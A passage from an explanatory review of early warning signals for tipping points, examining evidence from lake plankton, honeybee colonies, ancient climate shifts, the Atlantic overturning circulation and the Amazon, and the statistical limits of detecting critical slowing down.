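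Gsell and colleagues also compared each trend with trends in artificial series that had similar fluctuations but no approaching shift. Only three of the 64 trends were significant in more than half of these comparisons. Neither the mechanism nor the size of the shift explained which signals worked.

Because all five lakes had shifted, the study could not show how often the signals rise in real lakes that do not shift. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) addressed this question in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, using plankton records from nine lakes, including Lake Kinneret in Israel, Lake Kasumigaura in Japan and Windermere in England. They first identified likely tipping points, which had to meet four criteria. The plankton had to change abruptly both over time and in relation to temperature and nutrients, its abundance had to cluster around two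 levels, and there had to be signs of hysteresis.

O'Brien and colleagues applied these criteria separately to the plant plankton and the animal plankton of each lake, which gave 18 cases. Four cases met the criteria, each in a different lake. Since only one of the two groups qualified in each of these lakes, it is hard to say that any lake tipped as a whole. They call the classification a best guess. For example, hysteresis shows up only if outside conditions partly reversed during the record, so some true tipping points may not have qualified.

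The classification gave them 44 series heading towards a likely tipping point and 242 that were not. They tested the signals on single series and on several series combined, using monthly and yearly data. Some versions used a window of fixed length and looked for an upward trend, while others kept adding data and gave a warning when a signal moved too far from its past average. They also tested EWSNet, a machine-learning model that estimates the chance of a transition. For every method, they removed trends and seasonal patterns in whichever way best detected the known transitions, so the results should overstate how well the signals work.

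The best approach combined several series and kept adding data. Its estimated chance of classifying a series correctly was 59% with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% ranges, 38–77% and 47–87%, both include 50%. The traditional approach, a single series with a fixed window, managed 29% on yearly data. Separating series with a shift ahead from those without one explains some of these figures:

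| Method | Shifts recognised, monthly / yearly | Non-shifts recognised, monthly / yearly |
|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, unscaled | 92% / 88% | 20% / 6% |
| EWSNet, scaled | 12% / 8% | 77% / 97% |
| Best combined signal | 62% / 70% | 49% / 52% |

The two versions of EWSNet differ only in whether the training data were rescaled, and they err in opposite directions. The unscaled version raises an alarm for nearly every series. If its error rates on monthly data held across all 286 series, about 17% of its alarms would be correct, compared with the 15% of series that were heading for a shift. O'Brien and colleagues suggest it could still be useful where missing a shift is worse than intervening needlessly, but a manager who always intervened would do almost as well without it.

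### Is poor data to blame?

One explanation for these failures is that many lake shifts are not tipping points, so there is no reason to expect recovery to slow beforehand. This can only be part of the explanation, because O'Brien and colleagues tested the signals separately on the likely tipping points and still found none that was reliable. However, their test treated each kind of plankton as a guide to the whole lake, and recovery near a threshold may slow in only some kinds.

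Another explanation is that the records are too poor. Gsell and colleagues mention measurement error, infrequent sampling and large natural fluctuations. In *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review covering lakes, reefs, forests and fisheries, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) also report that many monitoring programmes produce records too short or too coarse for reliable detection, and that even good records can be ambiguous. They recommend treating the signals as estimates of changing resilience rather than predictions of imminent collapse. They also describe models in which recovery speeds up before a transition, so the usual signals fall. In those cases, better data would not help a method that looks for a rise.

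Batt and colleagues repeated the analysis of the five-minute readings from the Michigan lakes in 2015, using longer intervals between readings. The autocorrelation in Peter diverged from that in Paul in a similar way at each interval, which suggests that very frequent readings are not essential. However, the experiment lasted only 119 days, enough for about four monthly samples, so it could not show what would happen with monthly sampling.

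The length of the record sets a limit that faster sampling cannot remove. In the simple model of a system under random disturbances, once readings come much faster than the system recovers, the typical error in the estimated recovery rate, as a fraction of that rate, is about

√(2T/L)

where T is the recovery time and L is the length of the record. Suppose algae recover in 2 days. A 28-day window then gives an error of about 38%, whether the sensor reads every hour or every five minutes. Reducing the error to 10% would take 400 days of unchanging conditions. This fits the experience of Carpenter and colleagues in the bass experiment, who found that windows shorter than about 20 days gave noisy results. Their 28-day window could reveal a large fall in the recovery rate, but not a modest one.

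Routine monitoring is less suited to measuring recovery, whether it takes days or years. Monthly samples miss a recovery that takes days, and mostly record the weather and the seasons. If the important recovery takes years, as it may when sediment is involved, monthly or yearly samples can follow it, but the records cover too few years. The records in the nine-lake study had a median length of 17 years. For a recovery time of 2 years, the formula gives an error of nearly 50% using a whole record of that length, and splitting the record into earlier and later parts to look for a change makes the error larger.

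The experimenters had other advantages besides their data. They raised the pressure slowly relative to how fast the plankton responded, whereas most lakes receive nutrients in pulses while temperature and fishing also change. They could see from Paul Lake what the weather alone would do, while Gsell and colleagues had to use artificial series for this. They knew from earlier experiments and a model of Peter Lake that chlorophyll was worth measuring. Carpenter and colleagues say they designed the bass experiment to maximise the chance of detecting a warning.

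Such conditions are expensive to reproduce. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter acknowledges that intense, continuous monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem. Ward, Steele and colleagues noted in 2017 that managers had not yet made wide use of these signals in real lakes. The experimenters also knew that they were pushing Peter Lake towards a change, and roughly what that change would be. The manager of an ordinary lake has to work out whether a change is coming, and what kind, from the same record that is supposed to provide the warning.

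## Honeybee colonies

Beekeepers can compare many similar systems in the same weather, some of which will collapse while others survive. Lake managers rarely have this opportunity. The main danger to colonies, the parasitic mite *Varroa destructor* together with the deformed wing virus, is also well known and can destroy a colony within one or two years. Proverbio and colleagues applied their three questions to this case, using models, simulations and temperature records from ten hives. They concluded that recovery should slow before a colony dies, but that the slowing is very hard to detect and did not predict which hives would die.

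### A decline without a jump

They started from a model that Khoury, Myerscough and Barron (2011) published in *A Quantitative Model of Honey Bee Colony Population Dynamics*. The model divides adult workers into hive bees, which raise the young, and foragers, which leave the hive and soon die. When foragers die faster, hive bees start foraging at a younger age, which shortens their lives and leaves fewer bees to raise the next generation. The queen lays 2,000 eggs a day, but the fraction that become adults is N/(27,000 + N), where N is the number of adult bees, so a shrinking colony also replaces its losses more slowly.

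In healthy colonies a forager survives about 6.5 days of foraging. If that falls to 2.8 days and stays there, the model colony dies out. Solving the equations for the equilibrium, and linearising around it for the recovery time, gives:

| Forager deaths per day | Days of foraging | Adult bees | Recovery time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.154 | 6.5 | 22,800 | 51 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 7,400 | 75 |
| 0.30 | 3.3 | 3,300 | 131 |
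| 0.35 | 2.9 | 260 | 1,300 |

The colony dwindles smoothly to nothing at a death rate of 0.355, which makes this a transcritical bifurcation and not a fold. Recovery does slow without limit, but most of the bees are gone before it slows by much. At a death rate of 0.30 the colony has lost 86% of its healthy size, while recovery takes only 2.6 times as long. (Proverbio and colleagues give much quicker recovery, equivalent to 13 to 18 days, for death rates from 0.25 to 0.35. That is hard to reconcile with a threshold at 0.355, where the recovery time has to become infinite.)

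Two larger models have the same kind of threshold. Khoury, Barron and Myerscough (2013), in *Modelling Food and Population Dynamics in Honey Bee Colonies*, added food stores. *A deeper understanding of system interactions can explain contradictory field results* added early deaths among young bees, which lower the forager death rate that a colony can bear. Both models extend the first, so agreement among the three is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

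A different assumption produces a fold. *How Hives Collapse* (Dennis and Kemp, 2016) assumes that each bee's risk of dying rises as the colony shrinks, because fewer bees share foraging and defence. Colonies in this model have a critical minimum size, which rises to meet the healthy size as conditions worsen. The 2011 model leaves out at least one effect of this sort, as the 2011 paper mentions that small colonies cannot keep their brood (the eggs, larvae and pupae) warm. It is therefore unsettled whether real colonies dwindle gradually or collapse suddenly, but recovery should slow in both cases.

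Proverbio and colleagues also looked at the health of a single bee. A diagram of how nutrition, toxins, parasites and immunity affect one another allows two stable states, so an individual bee might tip from one to the other too. Nobody can track this in one bee over time, because every reliable way to measure a bee's health kills it.

### How much data the slowing needs

To test whether a beekeeper could detect the slowing, the team added random disturbances to the basic model and ran it at ten constant forager death rates, from 0.25 to just below the critical value. They computed the variance and autocorrelation of the colony's size at each rate, then used Kendall's τ to test whether each measure rose with the death rate. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of results that rise minus the share that fall, so it is 1 if every result is higher than the last and 0 if there is no trend.

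Both signals became statistically significant after about 1,600 days, provided the readings were less than 100 days apart. With one year of data, neither signal was significant except briefly, even at ten readings a day. Proverbio and colleagues describe 1,600 days as about four years, but each of the ten series is that long, so the whole test uses nearly 44 years of colony life, with an exact count of the bees and no winters.

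With a recovery time of 75 days, a year of readings gives the recovery rate to within about 64%, according to the error formula from the lake records. Raising the death rate from 0.25 to 0.30 lowers the recovery rate by only 43%, so a year is too short to distinguish this change from error.

### Ten hives in northern Italy

The real hives stood in two apiaries 4 kilometres apart. In 2018 researchers treated five colonies against mites and left five untreated. All the treated colonies survived, but four of the five untreated, infested colonies collapsed. From August to November, a probe in the middle of each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes. About once a month, at sunset, the researchers estimated the number of bees from how much of the comb the bees covered.

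Proverbio and colleagues recalculated each signal over time, using only the data available at each point, and measured how steadily it rose. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as they should before a collapse, but they also rose in many of the healthy hives. Someone who looked only at the infested hives might have mistaken the rise for a successful warning.

The team used the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to measure how well a signal separates hives that will collapse from hives that will survive. The curve plots the share of dying hives caught against the share of healthy hives flagged, for every possible alarm level. A stricter level flags fewer healthy hives but also catches fewer dying ones. The area under the curve is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen hive that will collapse as being in more danger than a randomly chosen hive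 that will survive. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect signal gives 1. An area below 0.5 means that the signal tends to rank the surviving hives as being in more danger.

| Signal | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The 20-minute readings were also used to test the daily minimum temperature, which scored 0.48, and the balance of slow and fast fluctuations, which scored 0.50. The plain mean performed best in both datasets.

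Ten hives are too few to rank the signals reliably. If each hive contributes one score, results for a signal with no predictive value, tested on four collapsing hives and six survivors, would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.2. All eight results are within one standard deviation of 0.5, so the data cannot establish that mean temperature predicts collapse better than autocorrelation, or even better than chance. Proverbio and colleagues treat the figures as exploratory.

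Ranking the hives only by whether they were infested is much simpler and did better, with an area of 0.92. The comparison is unfair because the experiment was set up to make infestation the difference between the groups, but it does show that the temperature signals revealed little of what a beekeeper could learn by looking for mites.

### Why the mean did best, and still did badly

There is good theoretical reason to expect a colony's average size to give better warning of collapse than its recovery rate. In a colony that dwindles to zero, the average falls steadily until it reaches the threshold. It is also far easier to estimate than a recovery rate. In the simple model of a randomly disturbed system, the typical error in the average is √(2T/L) times the standard deviation of the fluctuations, where T is again the recovery time and L is the length of the record. If a colony of 7,400 bees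 fluctuates by 5%, a year of counts gives its average size to within about 3%. A rise in the death rate from 0.25 to 0.30 cuts that size by 56%, so a year of counts would reveal the fall in size but not the accompanying change in the recovery rate.

That argument is about the number of bees, but the probes measured temperature. Bees work to keep the brood nest at 32–36 °C, as Stabentheiner, Kovac and colleagues (2021) describe in *Coping with the cold and fighting the heat*. They shiver their flight muscles to warm it, and fan or evaporate water to cool it. As long as enough bees remain to do this, the temperature barely changes while the colony shrinks. In four of the ten Italian hives, two infested and two treated, the temperature stayed steady between August and October as the number of bees fell. Later in the autumn, it dropped in three hives whose numbers were stable or growing.

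One reason for the mismatch is that bees' control of the nest temperature depends more on the amount of brood than on the number of adult bees, as the 2026 review *From Hive Sensors to Environmental DNA* reports. Without brood, a colony lets the nest grow cooler and its temperature vary more. Healthy colonies cut back on brood in autumn, so the season alone can lower the mean temperature and raise its variance. In nine of the ten hives, treated and infested alike, the temperature pattern changed abruptly between 7 and 22 October. The team subtracted a smooth curve from each record to remove the seasonal trend, but this does not remove a seasonal change in how tightly the bees control the temperature.

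Correlated noise can hide slowing as well as imitate it. When disturbances are independent, fluctuations start as an even mix of fast and slow, and slow ones come to dominate near the threshold. In nine of the ten hives, slow fluctuations already dominated before the October change, which left little room for a further shift. Part of the reason may be that a box full of wax and bees cannot warm or cool much in 20 minutes. A few of the sudden jumps in variance and autocorrelation coincided with researchers handling the sensors.

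The death rate may also have changed too fast for the theory to apply. A worsening infestation, a food shortage or bad weather can raise it within weeks, but the model colonies take months to recover from a disturbance.

### More hopeful results from other hives

Proverbio and colleagues were testing an earlier proposal by Colin, Dakos and colleagues, whose *Temperature as an early warning signal of honeybee colony failure* (2025) found in three datasets that failing colonies could be distinguished from healthy ones before they died by how they controlled their temperature. Colin, Dakos and colleagues' preprint, *Early warnings of bee colony failure* (2024), reported that the warning came weeks before death, early enough for a beekeeper to step in.

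The two studies' results may differ because the researchers analysed hive temperature differently. Colin's team compared colonies standing close together, which cancels much of the effect of weather and season. The Italian researchers looked for a trend within each hive's own record, so their method would not pick up a signal that was abnormal from the start. The hives were also in different climates, California and Sydney, and may have died of different causes. The definitions of death differed too. *Data from: Temperature as an early warning signal of honeybee colony failure* (2025) counts a colony as dead at 300 bees or fewer, while the Italian researchers waited until there were none. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that conditions, stresses or measurement methods could explain why the daily minimum temperature, which had looked promising before, failed as a warning signal in their hives.

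A related method treats hot and cold weather as a natural stress test. *Assessing Honey Bee Colony Health Using Temperature Time Series* (Arias-Calluari, Colin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a hive's temperature changes for each degree of change outside, allowing for a delay of about an hour. An empty box would change by a full degree. A typical healthy hive changes by about 0.05 degrees, and collapse set in at about 0.22. This measures how well a colony resists a disturbance rather than how fast it recovers. Three of the 22 hives collapsed, and their temperatures stayed in the normal range until about a week beforehand. Warnings before the final collapse lasted about two to seven days. Two hives that survived also triggered warnings, one for 11 days.

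In winter, when the bees huddle in a warm cluster, a simple temperature threshold gave clearer results. Minaud, Rebaudo and colleagues (2024), in *Temperature in overwintering honey bee colonies reveals brood status*, put about 35 sensors in each of 31 hives in France, Germany and Greece. They flagged a colony as collapsing when the gap between the hottest and coldest points of the nest fell below 9.5 °C. This caught all seven colonies that died, with five false alarms among the 24 survivors. In the five deaths they could follow fully, the decline took 8 to 22 days. They chose this threshold knowing which colonies had died, so it would probably do less well on new hives. Alarms would also be less reliable where deaths are rarer. If 10% of colonies died and the error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in three would be right.

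### What a weak alarm is worth

Proverbio and colleagues argue that an imperfect alarm could still help a beekeeper if it came a month early and led to preventive action. They could not measure the lead time because monthly counts don't show exactly when each colony collapsed. They did calculate when mean temperature would have triggered an alarm, using the threshold that best separated the groups in hindsight. With 20-minute readings, the alarm went off in all ten hives, with a median date of 20 September for the infested hives and 23 September for the treated ones. With daily averages, it went off in all five treated hives but in only two of the four that collapsed.

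Many false alarms can be acceptable if the response takes little effort, such as inspecting the hive. But an alarm that goes off in every hive each autumn is no more useful than a calendar reminder to inspect them. The useful information, such as the level of mite infestation, would come from the inspection. In *Significant, but not biologically relevant*, a study of 3,492 colonies over 15 years, the average autumn mite infestation was 13.67% in colonies that died over the winter and 3.27% in those that survived.

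## Ocean circulation, forests and past climate shifts

There is only one Atlantic Ocean and one Amazon rainforest, so researchers can't compare either with others like it, and neither has collapsed while anyone was measuring it. However, parts of the climate did shift abruptly in the distant past, and layers of ice and mud preserve a rough record of the periods before those shifts.

### Eight ancient shifts

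Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, looked for rising autocorrelation before eight such shifts. The oldest happened about 34 million years ago, when a tropical Earth acquired ice caps. The most recent, about 5,000 years ago, turned North Africa's savanna and scattered lakes into desert. The other six were the ends of four ice ages and two sudden changes during the thaw after the last one. The evidence comes from indirect records, such as dust blown into the sea off West Africa and hydrogen isotopes in Antarctic ice.

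The researchers cut each record off before the shift, judging the point by eye, and interpolated it to get evenly spaced readings. They then subtracted a smooth curve, because a slow drift in the climate would otherwise make neighbouring readings alike even if the climate recovered quickly from disturbances. Choosing how flexible to make the curve requires judgement, because a stiff curve leaves some drift behind and a very flexible one removes the slow fluctuations that critical slowing down should produce.

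They then calculated the autocorrelation in a window half as long as the record, moved the window step by step to the end, and used Kendall's τ to measure how steadily the autocorrelation rose. The windows overlap, as they did in the lake experiments, so a smooth upward curve of several hundred points can contain little more than two independent estimates.

Autocorrelation rose in all eight records, with τ between 0.17 and 0.83. Because overlapping windows often produce smooth trends by chance, Dakos and colleagues applied the method to thousands of artificial series that resembled the records but had no tipping point ahead. By this test, about half of the trends may well have been chance. The three that stood out from the artificial series came from the most detailed records and preceded the end of the tropical Earth, the end of the last ice age and the end of the Younger Dryas, a cold spell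 that interrupted the thaw. Taken together, the eight trends had a 0.003 probability of arising by chance.

The North African record had the fewest readings, about 30 before the shift, spaced almost a century apart. Some of its autocorrelations were negative, which slow recovery cannot explain because exp(−Δt/T) is always positive. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* describes a different warning sign before the same shift. Extreme events lasting 20 to 80 years recurred regularly, starting more than a thousand years before the shift. Readings almost a century apart would miss most of these events.

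### Records chosen because they end in a shift

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) raised a different objection, about how researchers choose their cases. The prosecutor's fallacy is to mistake the chance that a random person would match the evidence for the chance that a person who matches is innocent. In a Californian trial, a mathematician testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the court convicted. But among 6 million people, there would be a nearly 40% chance that at least one innocent person matched. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

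Something similar can happen with historical collapses. Chance disturbances rarely make a stable system collapse, but a long history contains many disturbances, and a researcher who searches it for abrupt shifts will pick out the rare collapses. Boettiger and Hastings tested whether such cases look different from the rest. They simulated a population under constant conditions, with no tipping point approaching. With the settings they give, the population settles at about 504 individuals and dies out if it falls much below 250. They ran the simulation 1,000 or 20,000 times (both numbers appear in the paper) and selected the 266 runs in which the population collapsed by chance.

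In these runs, autocorrelation and variance were more likely to rise before the collapse than in runs chosen at random. This happens because a population far below its equilibrium tends to recover, so it reaches the threshold for collapse only through an unusually rapid series of losses. The low readings during those losses are similar to one another, which raises the autocorrelation, and far from the average, which raises the variance.

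Boettiger and Hastings argue that these warnings shouldn't count as successes, even though the populations did collapse, because the populations were still strongly drawn back to equilibrium when the warning appeared, and most populations in that position would have survived. They also tried a stricter method, fitting a model of an approaching fold to the same 266 runs, and it correctly detected no approaching fold in any of them.

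Dakos and colleagues write that they did not use preliminary results to choose their examples. That rules out choosing records because they contained a warning, but they still chose records that ended in a shift. The artificial series do not correct for this, because nobody selected them for ending in a shift. Stopping each record early helps only if it removes the entire final excursion, and without a model of the system nobody knows where the excursion begins. The combined probability of 0.003 is therefore too low, though it is hard to say by how much. Boettiger and Hastings consider experiments with replicates the only real solution. The yeast cultures had replicates, as did the Michigan lakes to a lesser extent.

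### An ocean current that may have two states

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north. In the far north the water cools, and because it is cold and salty, it is dense enough to sink and return south at depth. Fresh water from rain, rivers and melting ice makes it less dense, which weakens the sinking.

The current also brings its own salt. If it weakens, less salt reaches the north, the water there becomes fresher, and the current weakens further. Henry Stommel showed in 1961 that this feedback can give the circulation two stable states. In a stripped-down version of his model, let q be the strength of the circulation, scaled so that q = 1 when temperature alone drives it. Let s be how much fresher the north is than the south, scaled so that q = 1 − s. If fresh water enters at a rate f and the current flushes it out at a rate q × s, then

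ds/dt = f − (1 − s)s

Solving for the stable equilibrium gives q = ½(1 + √(1 − 4f)), with a recovery rate of √(1 − 4f):

| Fresh water, f | Strength, q | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

At f = 0.25 the circulation reaches a fold. It drops from half strength to a weak flow in the opposite direction, and in this simple model it returns only when the freshwater input falls to zero. As in the pasture, just before the fold the recovery rate changes more than the state does. Between f = 0.20 and 0.24 the current weakens by 17%, while the recovery rate falls by 55%.

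It is uncertain whether the real Atlantic has this fold. Boers (2021), in *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, points to abrupt temperature swings during the last ice age, which many researchers link to the circulation switching between a strong and a weak state. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, models at every level of complexity can now produce an abrupt, irreversible weakening when researchers add enough fresh water. But many detailed climate models have only one stable state. This may be accurate, or the models may make the current too stable by underestimating how much fresh water it carries out of the northern Atlantic.

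Two recent simulations add to the doubt about a simple fold. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, warmed a model by up to 10 °C. The circulation weakened roughly in proportion to the warming, to levels that many researchers would call a collapse, but recovered promptly when the climate cooled. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, found that the outcome depended on how fast carbon dioxide rose. When it rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, the circulation was still stable at 5.5 °C of warming, but with faster increases it collapsed at 2 °C.

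If the danger comes from how fast conditions change, recovery may slow too late to give a warning, or may not slow at all. Dakos and colleagues had already doubted that slowing would be detectable in ocean heat over a century, because carbon dioxide was rising quickly compared with how fast the ocean responds.

### Sea temperature as a stand-in

Continuous measurements of the circulation's strength began only in 2004, so researchers use indirect evidence to estimate its earlier strength. A patch of ocean south of Greenland has cooled while almost everywhere else has warmed, as expected if the circulation were bringing less heat there. The usual index of its strength is the average sea surface temperature in this region, called the subpolar gyre, minus the global average.

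The index is an imperfect measure of the circulation's strength. Across simulations with recent climate models, the trends in the two have a correlation of about 0.7, so one trend accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Changes in the atmosphere can also cool the patch. *Regime shifts of AMOC-sea surface temperature relationship* reports that the link between the circulation and sea surface temperature varies over time in several models.

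Boers (2021) used four indices based on temperature, from 1870 to 2019, and four based on salinity, from 1900 to 2019. Boers calculated their variance, autocorrelation and recovery rate, using an estimate of the recovery rate that allows for disturbances becoming larger or more alike over time. A rate of 1 means a deviation is gone by the next reading, and 0 means it does not fade. The rate fell from close to 1 to close to 0 over the century. Nearly all the trends in the three measures were statistically significant, and they persisted with other window lengths and another temperature dataset.

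Correcting for changing disturbances makes this stronger evidence than a rise in autocorrelation alone. The agreement between the eight indices, which Boers calls independent, is weaker evidence than it appears because three of the four temperature indices centre on the same patch south of Greenland, and all eight describe one ocean over roughly the same period.

Boers concluded that the circulation may have lost almost all its stability and could be close to a critical transition. The climate models available at the time gave this conclusion little support. In 6 of 15 models, at least one simulation showed significant critical slowing down in the strength of the current, and in 3 models at least one showed it in the temperature index, but no model showed both.

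### Trying to put a date on it

If recovery is slowing, it is tempting to extend the trend to zero and read off a date. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen did this in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), and estimated that the circulation would tip around the middle of this century. They assumed that its strength x follows a fold,

dx/dt = −A(x − m)² + μ

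where A and m are constants and μ falls in a straight line over time until it reaches zero at the tipping point. The recovery rate is 2√(Aμ), so its square also falls in a straight line. This is Wissel's extrapolation from safe levels of stress, with time in place of a measured stress. The Ditlevsens added random disturbances and found the values, including the tipping date, that made the observed temperatures most likely.

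Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, including Boers, replied in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (2023) that neither the model nor the data could support a date. The equation describes any fold well near the threshold, but not necessarily farther away. Pollution particles probably masked some of the weakening in recent decades, so the push towards the threshold has not grown at a steady rate. In the Ditlevsens' fit, fluctuations fade in about four months, whereas the circulation in climate models fluctuates most strongly over 5 to 100 years. A slow natural swing could therefore look like a trend towards collapse.

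Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 artificial series from each of several simple models. When the data came from an equation other than the one the method assumes, the estimated tipping dates tended to be too early. One model had no tipping point, only a drifting average and successive disturbances that became more alike. The method still produced tipping dates for it, about a fifth of them before 2023.

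The choice of temperature record made an even larger difference. The number of ship and buoy readings has grown greatly since 1850, and datasets fill the early gaps in different ways. HadISST, the dataset the Ditlevsens used, smooths periods with few readings, so its variance rises partly because coverage improves. It was the only one of four datasets in which variance rose over the whole period. The method gave a tipping date for the Ditlevsens' own index in the 2000s with one version of the data and in the 3000s with another. With other indices, some dates fell after 4700, and some series gave no tipping date.

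Errors in the data affect an estimated tipping date more than a trend, because the remaining time is roughly the present distance from the threshold divided by the speed of approach. If the speed could be close to zero, the time could be almost unlimited. The slowing remained statistically significant despite errors in the data, but the same errors gave tipping dates from 2050 to never. Ben-Yami and colleagues therefore still accept the slowing as evidence that the system has become less stable, which is a more cautious position than Boers's earlier suggestion that the threshold could be close.

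### No slowing in 27 climate models

If something other than a weakening circulation can slow the recovery of sea temperatures, it might also do so in climate models. Ben-Yami, Blaschke and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation*, using 27 models from CMIP6, a project in which research centres run the same experiments on their own models. *PLOS Climate* published the final version, Boers (2026), in October.

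The researchers used 133 simulations of the period 1850–2014. From each they took the temperature index and the strength of the circulation at two latitudes, which gave 399 series. They removed slow trends with a 50-year running average, then calculated the recovery rate, autocorrelation and variance in 60-year windows. They compared each trend with trends in 1,000 artificial series with the same typical fluctuations, and counted it as significant if chance would produce it no more than 5% of the time.

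By that standard, chance alone should produce about seven significant results among the 133 temperature series. In the 2024 preprint, recovery slowed significantly in four of them. No simulation showed significant trends in all three measures, although the observed index does. The published paper concludes that none of the 27 models shows slowing recovery in the index, in marked disagreement with observations.

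Results for the strength of the circulation were less clear. In the preprint, recovery slowed significantly in 32 of the 266 strength series, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Four models had more significant trends than chance would easily explain, but many of their runs showed no slowing. In a poster with the same title, Ben-Yami, Blaschke and colleagues (2026) suggest that the circulation in those four models is only starting to lose stability. The circulation does not collapse abruptly before 2100 in any of the 27 models.

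One explanation for the gap, favoured in the published paper, is that the real circulation is losing stability and the models are too stable to reproduce this. The models include weather, natural ocean cycles, greenhouse gases and pollution, and none of these produced the observed slowing in the index. The cause must then be something the models lack, and a weakening circulation is the obvious candidate. As the poster states, this argument assumes that at least some of the models represent well any other process that could slow the index.

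The other possibility is that the models lack something else. Water sinks in different parts of the subpolar gyre in different models, and in some it does not sink there at all. In many models the circulation grew stronger for much of the historical period, probably because they overestimate the effect of pollution, so they do not reproduce the recent history of the index either. The models also do not reproduce how temperatures were measured. They have a temperature for every place and month, while the observed record starts with scattered readings from ships and becomes more complete over time. The observed slowing remained significant when researchers included the known uncertainties in the temperature datasets, so poor early coverage is unlikely to explain all of it. However, this check covers only the errors that the datasets' makers have estimated.

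The comparison makes it less likely that a process the models simulate well caused a false alarm. It cannot show that the index would warn of a real collapse, because the circulation did not collapse in any of the models. In four of the simulations, the subpolar gyre later changed abruptly, and the index showed no slowing beforehand. Ben-Yami and colleagues find this reassuring, since it suggests that a collapse of the gyre alone would not set off a false alarm about the wider circulation. However, the index measures the gyre's temperature, so this could equally be a missed warning, unless the change was still too far off in 2014 for slowing to appear.

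The preprint said that the results could not show whether slowing can detect a coming collapse. The published version says that the observed signal is likely a sign of a change in the circulation. This change in conclusion depends mostly on assuming that the models include every other cause of the signal but misrepresent the circulation's stability. Both assumptions could be true, but there is little independent evidence that the models include every other cause.

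### The Amazon from space

Satellites offer a more direct view of the Amazon, where drought and clearing could turn rainforest into more open land. In *Pronounced loss of Amazon rainforest resilience since the early 2000s* (2022), Boulton, Lenton and Boers reported critical slowing down in satellite measurements of the forest. Researchers can also compare many patches of forest, and *Monitoring the Multiple Stages of Climate Tipping Systems from Space* notes that warning signs may appear in local patterns of vegetation within years. But neighbouring patches share the same droughts, so they are not independent replicates.

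Long satellite records combine data from several instruments, and switching to a better one can look like slowing. If the forest's true autocorrelation is 0.6 and measurement error has as much variance as the forest, the measured autocorrelation is 0.3. If a new sensor cuts the error variance to a quarter, the measured value rises to 0.48 although the forest has not changed. The total variance also falls by more than a third, whereas real slowing should raise both. Filling a gap in the data with a straight line makes readings more alike, while a single false spike raises the variance and usually lowers the autocorrelation. Researchers were still working on these problems in December 2026, when AIMES's *Data Issues, Resilience Indicators & Tipping Point Detection*, a webinar run by an international network of Earth system scientists, included talks on conflicting forest data and conflicting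 indicators. The slowing in the Amazon may be real, but it is safer to believe it where different instruments and indicators agree.

### What machine learning adds

Machine learning may help most where the usual signals are weakest. In *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026) describe a system's behaviour with a small set of patterns that each fade or oscillate at a fixed rate, and measure how badly the description fits. The misfit should grow near a fold. It should also grow when a system lags behind fast-changing conditions, if researchers supply a record of those conditions. In simulations of tipping caused by rapid change, autocorrelation and variance rose whether or not the system tipped, while the misfit rose much more in the runs that did. A neural network that learned which features to track separated the two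 kinds of run even better. Caltech's *Forecasting Tipping Points with AI* (2026) also reports progress on deep-learning models that predict irreversible climate shifts. These methods still need examples of systems that tip and systems that do not. For the Atlantic, the examples come from climate models, which disagree about whether it can tip. The real-world tests by Nathaniel and colleagues included the end of the tropical Earth and a 1996 power blackout, so Boettiger and Hastings's objection applies to them too.

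### One history

In one test, Nathaniel and colleagues used ten runs of a NASA climate model under the same moderate emissions scenario. The Atlantic circulation stayed fairly strong in eight runs and weakened markedly in two, so researchers can check whether a signal rose more in the two than in the eight. They can't make this comparison with the real ocean because it provides only one run, and nobody yet knows whether its circulation will stay fairly strong or weaken markedly.

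More indices would not solve this. They can reveal a faulty measurement, but if chance produced an unusual century in the Atlantic, every good index of the Atlantic would show it. More frequent readings do not help much either, as the lake records showed. By the error formula used there, the recovery rate can be estimated from a 60-year window to within about 26% if deviations last 2 years, and to within about 58% if they last 10. The temperature record since 1870 contains only two such windows that do not overlap.

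Without replicates, the case for a tipping point depends heavily on knowing the mechanism, and indirect measurement weakens the link to that mechanism. The slower recovery appears in the temperature of a patch of sea. Inferring a collapse of the circulation from it requires assuming that the temperature reflects the current, that the current has a second state, and that conditions are changing slowly enough for a fold bifurcation to matter. Better statistics on the temperature record would not settle the second or third assumption.

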